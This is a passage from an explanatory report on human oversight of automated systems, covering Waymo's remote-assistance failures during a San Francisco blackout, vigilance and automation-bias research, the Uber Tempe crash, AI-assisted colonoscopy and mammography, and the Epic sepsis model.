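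*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's emergency services, describes some of the consequences. It lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. An ambulance arrived 40 minutes late after a disabled Waymo stopped it on the way. Another Waymo blocked a fire engine heading to a burning building.

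The city and the company disagree about when the trouble began. Firefighters arriving at the burning substation at about 2:20 p.m. had to move a Waymo to make room for more crews, well before the surge at 5 p.m. Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's emergency management department, told a hearing in March 2026 that problems had started almost immediately, The Voice of San Francisco reported. Both accounts could be right if a few cars were in the way before the queue of requests became unmanageable.

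Emergency dispatchers also had to wait on the telephone. They called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. At 5:46 p.m. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's co-chief executive about the car blocking the fire engine, according to a San Francisco Chronicle story carried by Mass Transit (2026). California has since adopted rules that require companies to answer such calls within 30 seconds.

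Suspending the service did not clear the streets at once. Reports to the city were most frequent between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped taking passengers. The company could refuse new trips immediately, but it still had to get hundreds of cars through the congestion or find somewhere to park them. Its agents could not drive the cars themselves. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but as of February 2026 it had never used it outside training.

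### What went wrong in the queue

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not help so many cars at once. He thought the company should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble. Waymo's managers later said they had not paused service immediately because their protocol was to get riders to their destinations. They stopped it around the time it became clear that the utility's estimates for restoring power had been too optimistic.

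Koopman's criticism fits the time budget. Managers, like the operator at the tank, have to notice, diagnose, decide and act, and here nearly an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension. During that time, every car still carrying passengers through the dark area could add to the queue. Letting a car finish its trip is sensible when only that car has a problem, but much less so when the whole fleet may be about to stop.

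William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, drew nearly the opposite lesson, arguing that the jams could have been resolved if the cars had been allowed to proceed without the human check. The 7,000 crossings are some support for this, but Waymo has not said how many of them an agent approved. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell how often the check prevented a mistake and how often it only delayed a correct decision.

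Waymo's changes partly address both views. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. An internal alert goes off when questions about dead signals suddenly increase, so that managers can act sooner. The company also gave its hotline staff more training and set up a system for prioritising urgent problems. At the March hearing, however, its representatives would not say when they would increase capacity, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority.

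More agents might not have been enough. If each of the 7,000 crossings had needed a 30-second check by an agent, the total would have been about 58 hours of work, which 70 agents could finish in less than an hour. This calculation is rough, because staffing in December may have been different, the agents also served other cities, and stuck cars may have sent repeated requests. Still, it suggests that the day's total workload was manageable and that the problem was when the requests arrived and how Waymo handled them.

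The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith raised this possibility in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* before Waymo published its explanation. He had seen companies in the industry with inadequate systems for sorting and assigning requests, and thought these could make delays grow well beyond what a staff shortage would cause. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so a car at the back can't move even if an agent answers it first.

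Experts quoted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) suspected that the blackout had cut the cellular link between the cars and the agents, but Waymo later said that requests had reached the agents and waited too long for an answer. Outsiders cannot test Waymo's account with the load formula because Waymo, like the six other companies Senator Markey asked, has not disclosed how often its cars request help.

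### Why requests for help arrive together

On a normal afternoon, cars request help for unrelated reasons, such as a double-parked van or roadworks, so the requests are spread out. If 800 cars each request help about once an hour, the agents receive around 13 requests a minute and seldom more than 25. A blackout gives all the cars the same problem. If a quarter of them reach a dark signal and request help in the same minute, the agents receive 200 requests.

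Identical software makes the bunching worse. At a dead traffic signal, some human drivers hesitate, but others edge forward and get traffic moving. Cars running the same program are likely to hesitate in the same circumstances. A hospital that uses one alert model on every ward faces a similar risk, because a network fault that corrupts the model's input could set off false alarms throughout the building. Staffing based on the average number of alerts would then be far too low.

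An emergency can also occupy the people who would normally help. Calls to San Francisco's 911 line were about 40 per cent above average on the day of the blackout, and calls to the fire department rose by 58 per cent. Most of these calls had nothing to do with driverless cars, but firefighters had to leave other work to move stranded Waymos. Waymo had begun recalling some cars at about 3 p.m. because its own facilities had lost power.

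Waymo could have foreseen much of this. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, told Axios that the blackout was "not an edge case" because California often loses power. Staffing for the worst hour of the year would leave most agents idle the rest of the time, so operating organisations have a strong reason to reduce the number of requests instead. Waymo's blackout marker reduces requests caused by dead traffic signals, but not those with other causes. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported that dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display on 4 July 2026, and that some ran out of power and needed towing.

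Taking cars off the road early works against a wider range of causes. Before a storm on 18 November 2026, Waymo reduced its Bay Area fleet, then paused the service at about 11 a.m. as streets flooded. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026) nevertheless lists one car blocking a flooded intersection and another disabled elsewhere in the city. That is far fewer than in the blackout, although the two events are hard to compare. Waymo had time to prepare because the storm was forecast. An earthquake, the case that worries Koopman most, would come without a forecast and could stop the whole fleet while it was carrying passengers.

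## Watching a system that usually works, and taking over when it fails

Waymo's remote agents wait for a car to send a request for help, but many other overseers get no such request. They have to watch a system that nearly always works, notice when it fails, and take over, often using skills they have had little chance to practise because the system usually does the task.

### The decline of attention

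During the Second World War, British airmen searching for submarines by radar seemed to miss more of them the longer they watched. The psychologist Norman Mackworth recreated the problem in a laboratory and reported the results in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). A pointer moved around a blank dial in small steps, one per second. Twelve times in each half-hour, at irregular intervals, it jumped two steps at once, and the participant had to press a key. The double jump was easy to see, but participants missed about 16 per cent of the jumps in the first half-hour and 26 to 28 per cent in each of the next three. When they swapped with a partner every half-hour, their miss rate stayed close to its starting level.

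Rare events are also easier to miss. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did, and a fault in a well-run plant may be far rarer than that.

Little was at stake in either experiment, and a trained operator protecting a town's water supply might do better. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) came closer to a real control room. Their participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while software monitored the engine gauges. The software sometimes missed a fault, which the participants then had to catch. They caught 82 per cent of these failures when the software's reliability kept changing, but only 33 per cent when it stayed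 constant. When watching the gauges was their only task, they caught nearly all the failures.

So the participants could see the failures, but they were focused on something else. It is sensible to look less often at a gauge that seldom needs attention when other work is waiting, and control-room operators nearly always have other work.

### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the wider problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial plants and aircraft. She argued that designers automate a job because they consider the operator unreliable, but designers also make mistakes, and the operator has to cope with those mistakes. Designers also leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, so nobody has planned the remaining job as a whole. Most of it is monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails.

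Bainbridge used Mackworth's work to argue that even a motivated person cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Engineers can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Making operators write down the readings doesn't keep them attentive, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

She saw a more serious difficulty in asking the operator to judge the decisions of a system that the company installed because it does the job better than the operator. Green makes the same complaint about government algorithms. If the computer weighs more measurements than a person can, and faster, the operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

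Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. If the reservoir tank springs a leak, the controller runs the pump for longer and the level on the screen stays normal. The level starts to fall only when the leak exceeds the pump's capacity, and by then the operator has lost hours in which a crew could have repaired it.

Taking over is also hard because manual skills fade without use, and an unusual situation takes more skill than normal operation. Operators' knowledge of the process fades too, since they build it by acting and seeing the results. Bainbridge pointed out that the operators of her day had learned their skills by running plants by hand, and that later generations would not have that experience. Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the process. Some came in early to get a feel for the plant before taking control, but an unexpected alarm leaves no time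 for that.

She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators get the least practice. An organisation that buys automation to save on staff is unlikely to have budgeted for that training.

Bainbridge reasoned mostly from earlier research, and some parts of her argument have held up better than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying remained fairly good despite little recent practice, but they had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Her point about knowledge therefore seems stronger than her point about manual control, at least for people who once learned to fly by hand.

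### Situation awareness and handover

The engineer Mica Endsley gave the operator's mental picture its usual name, situation awareness. Her 1995 definition has three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. An operator might see that the tank is at 3.8 metres, realise that the pump should have stopped by now, and work out that water will reach the road in ten minutes. An operator who only sees the number has reached only the first level and may not act.

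Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) tested how automation affects this picture in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. Participants made navigation decisions with different amounts of help from an expert system, which then failed. After the failure, those who had relied on full automation took longer to decide than those who had worked by hand. They had perceived the information about as well as the others but understood it less. These effects were smaller with partial automation, which left people some part in the decision. Since the fully automated group had already seen the information they needed, a better display might not have helped them.

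A person taking over has to recover this picture, and Gaube and colleagues treat sufficient situation awareness as a requirement for a safe handover. Recovering it can take much longer than grabbing the controls. In a driving simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after the automation handed back control, so a time budget that ends when the driver touches the wheel would leave out most of the recovery.

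### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 44 miles an hour, with an employee in the driver's seat to supervise it. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructed how the software had classified her.

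| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
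| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors had detected her in plenty of time. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it could not determine that she was steadily crossing the road. Its designers had also not programmed it to account for pedestrians who intend to cross away from a crosswalk.

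When the software finally detected the danger, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to keep false alarms from causing violent braking, and relied on the operator to act in the meantime. The software did not warn her when the delay began. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, as the system planned a gradual slowdown. She began steering 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour, and braked after the impact.

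The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. Over the whole trip, she was looking down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her last long glance down began about six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to avoid hitting her.

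The operator's distraction was deliberate, whereas Mackworth's participants lapsed while trying to pay attention. But she had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the inadequate monitoring of a system that rarely fails. After reviewing the research, it concluded that "humans are very poor at this task".

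The board named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. Uber had cameras facing its operators but seldom checked the recordings, though the checks it did make caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. Uber had also cut the crew from two people to one about five months earlier, which removed a colleague who could have helped watch the road and might have objected to the phone. The company had no safety division or dedicated safety manager.

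Uber could have predicted the distraction from its own disciplinary records, but prosecutors decided in 2019 that the company was not criminally liable. The person in the driver's seat pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

### Skill loss among endoscopists

CISA and its partners list the loss of manual operating skills among the risks of AI in industrial plants. The most discussed recent evidence for such a loss comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to spot polyps during colonoscopies. It measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

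After the software arrived in late 2021, the date of the appointment decided whether it was switched on. This let the researchers compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The rate fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The association remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

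A comment published with the study, quoted in a press release on Scimex, called it the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. The study's design doesn't support so strong a claim, because there was no comparison group of centres that never adopted AI. Anything else that changed that winter could have affected the result, and the workload did change. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long each examination took.

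Examinations with AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, a higher rate than in unaided examinations at the time but lower than in unaided examinations before AI was introduced. This raises a similar doubt, because relying on the software may have made the doctors less careful even while using it, or something unrelated may have lowered detection in both groups. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

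Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less focused and motivated when working without AI. To defend their short study period, they also argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months. If so, a change in attention is a more likely explanation than deskilling. The difference matters to hospitals because a reminder might restore attention, while lost skill needs retraining.

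In contrast, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a journal commentary on a later study by Okumura and colleagues, treats that study's results as a reassuring sign that doctors learn from the software over time. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors would work both with and without AI. Until such trials settle the question, the Polish result gives hospitals good reason to keep measuring how well their doctors do without AI.

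### Keeping people ready

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift. A 1996 study by Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Molloy gives this some support, since participants who briefly took back a task from the automation were better at detecting its failures afterwards. However, the Polish doctors did nearly half of their examinations without AI after its introduction, and their unaided detection rate still fell. If AI caused the fall, regular manual work alone did not prevent it. Manual practice also gives patients or customers worse service when the automation performs better than the operators.

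Simulator drills avoid that drawback and let operators practise emergencies that would be too dangerous to create in a real plant. But operators can learn to pass a particular drill without learning to handle the emergency itself. Casner and colleagues (2013) found that airline pilots handled emergencies well when these came in the form used in training, but less reliably when the same emergencies came as a surprise. Annemarie Landman and colleagues (2018) trained pilots with varied, unpredictable scenarios and found that they did better in a surprise test than pilots who had trained with predictable ones. A water company that runs the same pump failure drill every spring may therefore be testing little more than whether its operators remember the drill.

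Mackworth's results with half-hour swaps support rotating staff, but few control rooms could change staff that often, and each new person has to work out what the plant is doing. After the crash, Uber limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. This reduces fatigue, but Mackworth's participants began to miss signals much sooner than that.

Giving the operator a real part in the work looks more promising for long shifts, given Endsley and Kiris's results with partial automation. At the reservoir, the operator could estimate tomorrow's demand before seeing the model's forecast. Another method, used in airports, is to insert images of fake weapons into baggage X-rays and tell the screener afterwards. This makes targets less rare and lets supervisors check who is still paying attention.

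Uber also restored the second crew member and installed cameras that alert this person when the driver looks away from the road for several seconds. The NTSB said these changes began to address the problem. A driver can still watch the road without understanding what is happening there, and the cameras would not detect this.

### The case for removing the person

People get drunk, fall asleep and misjudge distances, so if the automation is good enough, removing them may reduce total harm even though nobody is left to catch its mistakes. The remedies so far make sense only if keeping a person is worthwhile. Driverless taxis are the best test of the argument for removing people because they now drive enough for researchers to count crashes.

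*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. The researchers work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund. Companies that run driverless cars have to report even small scrapes, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read the companies' incident descriptions and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers.

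According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars were in crashes with injuries 81 per cent less often than human drivers. The reduction in all crashes ranged from 76 per cent in Phoenix to 35 per cent in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4 per cent higher than that of humans. Sorting the crashes required judgement, but the method may well have been biased against Waymo, because human drivers often fail to report crashes that a reasonable person would report.

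Waymo publishes newer figures, covering 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. They show 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries and 95 per cent fewer with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The company adjusts the human rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive and for unreported injury crashes. It cannot adjust for the time of day, and none of its cities gets much snow. The agreement with IIHS on injuries is reassuring, but both comparisons start from the same federally required crash reports.

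Deaths are harder to assess, and Philip Koopman told The New Republic in *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that nobody yet has enough data on them. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so average driving over Waymo's distance would produce about three deaths. With so few expected deaths, chance could easily hide a real difference or create a false one.

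Critics also dispute which drivers Waymo should be compared with. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, so beating it doesn't show that Waymo is safer than a sober professional in a new car. The group Impact NYC reported that Waymo had fewer injury crashes than New York's for-hire fleet but a higher rate of serious ones. Andrew Miller rejects that finding in his transport newsletter. Waymo says that no public data allow a full comparison with taxi or ride-hailing drivers.

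Zipper (2026) argues in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* that the answer is still unknown, partly because driverless cars make mistakes people would not, such as driving into floodwater. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies that the frequency of such mistakes is what matters, and that Waymo's record should be judged separately from those of weaker companies. The reply is convincing on injuries, because an unfamiliar kind of crash is no worse for the victim than a familiar one, and crash totals already include both. But they leave out other harm, such as the ambulance delayed during the San Francisco blackout.

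The evidence therefore favours removing the driver from Waymo's cars in the cities studied, but it does not support the arrangement in Tempe, where a person had to supervise an unfinished system. IIHS warns that supervising partly automated cars is mentally tiring and that many drivers trust the technology too much. The Waymo result cannot be applied to other companies, because most do not publish the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate.

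Utilities would struggle to produce similar evidence. If a reservoir overflows once in twenty years, its owner has almost no accidents to count. The owner would have to use a simulator to compare the automation with and without an operator, and the comparison would cover only the faults that somebody had thought to include.

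## Judging an AI's advice or answering its question

The test driver in Tempe had to notice danger without any prompting. A doctor who uses diagnostic software instead decides whether to follow its assessment of each patient. These decisions keep the doctor busy, but they don't guarantee that the doctor's judgement stays independent of the software.

### From an alert to a treatment

After a sepsis alert, a nurse examines the patient and calls a doctor, who orders blood tests and an antibiotic. A pharmacist checks the order, and the nurse connects the drip. If the patient doesn't have sepsis, three people have had a chance to notice by then.

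A missed case doesn't get the same checks. If the model gives a septic patient a low score, no alert prompts staff to check the patient. They may still recognise the illness on their ordinary rounds, unless they have come to assume that a patient without an alert is well.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output, or its lack of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. It can lead people to act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the system missed it (an error of omission).

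In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) measured errors of commission. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images, and showed them ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis by Sánchez (2026), reports that inexperienced readers rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

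The experiment did not use a real AI product, no patient's treatment depended on the answers, and the error rate was far higher than in clinical software. It therefore shows that wrong advice can sway even experts, but not how often this happens in practice. Rarer errors might do less damage in total, though each one could be harder to catch.

Sánchez also describes an eye-tracking study of errors of omission. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Among the cancers that the AI missed, the readers typically found 71 per cent without the software but only 39 per cent with it. The study was small and had an unusually large number of AI errors, but the size of the drop is worrying. In this study, when the software missed a cancer, using it made readers more likely to miss the cancer too, which a hospital might not expect.

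Experience may offer some protection against wrong advice. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 study, had nine readers examine 20 brain scans twice, once with AI. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings with AI, compared with 19 of 30 without it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. But the study had only three readers at each level of experience, and the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment did much worse with wrong advice.

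Training doesn't reliably prevent the problem either. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI could consult a large language model on six written cases. Those whose model gave seriously wrong advice in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the harm.

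In another experiment, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when they believed it came from a human expert as when they believed it came from AI, so some of the problem has little to do with AI. Hospitals still have a particular reason to worry about AI, because the same model may advise every ward.

Following advice can also be a sensible response to new information. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, published in June 2026, asked radiology residents why they revised their assessments after seeing an AI's output. Some changed a rating because the output showed them something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason. Those residents may have become more confident without looking at the image again.

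### Why biased readers can still do better with AI

The best evidence that AI advice helps comes from the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with AI support or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Sánchez reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and cut the reading workload by 44 per cent. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common in the AI group, which suggests that the lighter workload did not lead to more missed cancers. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

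A made-up example shows how AI can help people prone to automation bias if it is accurate enough. Suppose a radiologist reads 80 per cent of scans correctly when working alone, 95 per cent when the software gives correct advice and 30 per cent when it gives wrong advice. If the software is right 95 per cent of the time, the radiologist's overall accuracy rises to about 92 per cent. If the software is right only 70 per cent of the time, the radiologist's accuracy falls to about 76 per cent. The software has to be right more than about 77 per cent of the time for the radiologist to do better with it than alone. Model drift could therefore turn a helpful product into a harmful one even if the radiologist used it in the same way.

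### Results from human-AI teams

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, looked for synergy, where people and AI together do better than either alone, in 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

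When people were better than the AI at the task, the combination did better than either alone (0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (−0.54). One research team found both patterns using the same experimental design. In identifying fake hotel reviews, its software was 73 per cent accurate, people 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. In classifying pictures of birds, the software was again 73 per cent accurate, but people reached 81 per cent and the combination 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to distrust the software. If so, this supports Green's objection to having staff check an algorithm that outperforms them.

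Synergy is a demanding standard, though. A hospital that has to leave the diagnosis to a doctor mainly needs to know whether the doctor does better with the software, and on average doctors did. Average scores can also hide how serious the errors are, and a doctor who adds several harmless errors but prevents a fatal one may be well worth keeping involved.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (0.53). In the smaller group of experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (−0.35). Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but those experiments may have differed in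 other ways. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the agents may also have misread some studies without anyone noticing.

Doctors using a model can perform much worse than the model alone, as a trial by Goh and colleagues (2024) found. Fifty physicians worked through difficult written cases, and half of them could consult GPT-4 as well as ordinary reference sources. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the gap between models and doctors on such cases is probably wider today.

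Better timing might help doctors make more use of the advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study from September 2026, tested a voice-based assistant that made suggestions while doctors were still gathering information. The study found signs of over-reliance. That is a reason to test such an assistant with wrong suggestions before using it with patients.

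### When explanations help

Explanations are most useful when they make advice easier to check. If software draws a box around a suspicious spot on a mammogram, the radiologist can look at the spot and judge it. A fluent argument that a patient has a rare disease is harder to check, because checking it takes nearly as much reasoning as making the diagnosis. Sánchez thinks this could be why AI has helped doctors more with images than with open-ended diagnosis, although no trial has tested the idea.

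Many explanations also don't show how the model reached its answer. Heat maps and lists of influential factors are often approximations computed afterwards, and two methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. Even an accurate list can mislead. If a sepsis alert lists a fast heart rate and a raised white cell count, the nurse can confirm both readings, but a patient recovering from surgery may have both without having sepsis. The nurse may then trust the alert more without being any better at telling whether it is right.

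Experiments on explanations have had mixed results. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect in their 2024 analysis, but in 2026 they found that AI improved people's performance more when it gave an explanation. The later result doesn't rule out misplaced trust. If a model is usually right, anything that persuades people to follow it will tend to raise their average score, even if they also follow more of its mistakes. A hospital testing an explanation should therefore measure separately how often staff accept correct advice and how often they reject wrong advice.

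### Base rates and alert fatigue

Checking advice takes time, and when an illness is rare, most alerts can be false even if the model is fairly good. Suppose a hospital screens 1,000 patients, of whom 20 have sepsis. The model flags 80 per cent of the patients with sepsis (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 90 per cent of the others unflagged (its specificity). It therefore produces 16 true alerts and 98 false ones.

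| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| No sepsis | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 114 alerts, about one in seven, are right. This share, called the positive predictive value, is low because patients without sepsis outnumber those with it by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alerts. Catching all 20 septic patients would raise the share only to about one in six, while halving the false alerts would raise it to one in four. If 200 of the 1,000 patients had sepsis, the original model would be right in two out of three alerts.

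If each alert takes five minutes to check, staff spend more than eight hours on the 98 false ones. A nurse who dismissed every alert unread would be correct about six times out of seven. Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond less carefully, or not at all, after many false alerts. The hospital could raise the threshold to get fewer alerts, but the model would then miss more septic patients.

Alert fatigue and automation bias can occur together. The same nurse might ignore alerts and still find their absence reassuring. In the example, a patient without an alert has about a 0.5 per cent chance of having sepsis, down from 2 per cent before screening, but this group still includes four patients with undetected sepsis.

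### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, released its first sepsis model in 2018. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it before anyone had evaluated it independently. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) then tested it on 38,455 hospital stays. Sánchez reports that it caught only 33 per cent of sepsis cases and that only 12 per cent of its alerts were right.

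In a 2021 study, Epic's sepsis model had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later combined three outside studies and found an AUC of 0.65, so the 2021 result was not peculiar to one hospital. Ward staff could hardly have discovered the problem themselves, because the model produces no alert when it misses a case.

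Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own patients' records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. It did better than the first version at all four, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92. With the threshold set to catch 60 per cent of cases, 13 to 26 per cent of the flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7 to 14 per cent for the old version. When the new version caught a case, it typically did so 1.4 to 7.1 hours before staff first showed signs of suspecting sepsis, depending on the site. That could be enough time to change the treatment, although the study did not test whether the model saved lives.

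The share of flagged patients who had sepsis also depended on how common sepsis was at each hospital. The model was most accurate at MetroHealth in Cleveland, with an AUC of 0.92, but only 20 per cent of the patients it flagged there had sepsis. At Oregon Health & Science University the AUC was lower, at 0.85, yet 26 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis, because sepsis was more than three times as common there as at MetroHealth.

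Staff still face many alerts because the model recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes. To catch one case of sepsis that will develop within 12 hours, staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces their number, but Wong and colleagues point out that it doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate.

The 60 per cent figure also excludes patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet, because Epic considers the scores unreliable for them. At the University of Michigan, these patients made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases. Counting them as missed would reduce the share of cases caught there to about 42 per cent. Emergency staff may recognise many of these patients without the software, but a hospital board that heard only the 60 per cent figure could easily overestimate how many patients the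 model covers.

As of August 2025, 731 hospitals used the new version, according to Epic, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original. The score needed to catch 60 per cent of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across the four health systems, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more patients or send its staff far too many alerts.

### The school bus in Austin

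Sometimes a person gives the wrong answer to a question from the software. Just before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. A Waymo car with nobody inside was approaching from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

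Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car had passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The car behind followed, and there was no crash.

The car was behaving correctly until it received the answer. Waymo says that its software decides whether to use an agent's advice, so it could in principle have rejected the "No". The NTSB's preliminary account does not explain why the agent gave that answer or what the agent could see. If the images were unclear, the agent lacked what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, and telling agents to pay more attention would not solve the problem.

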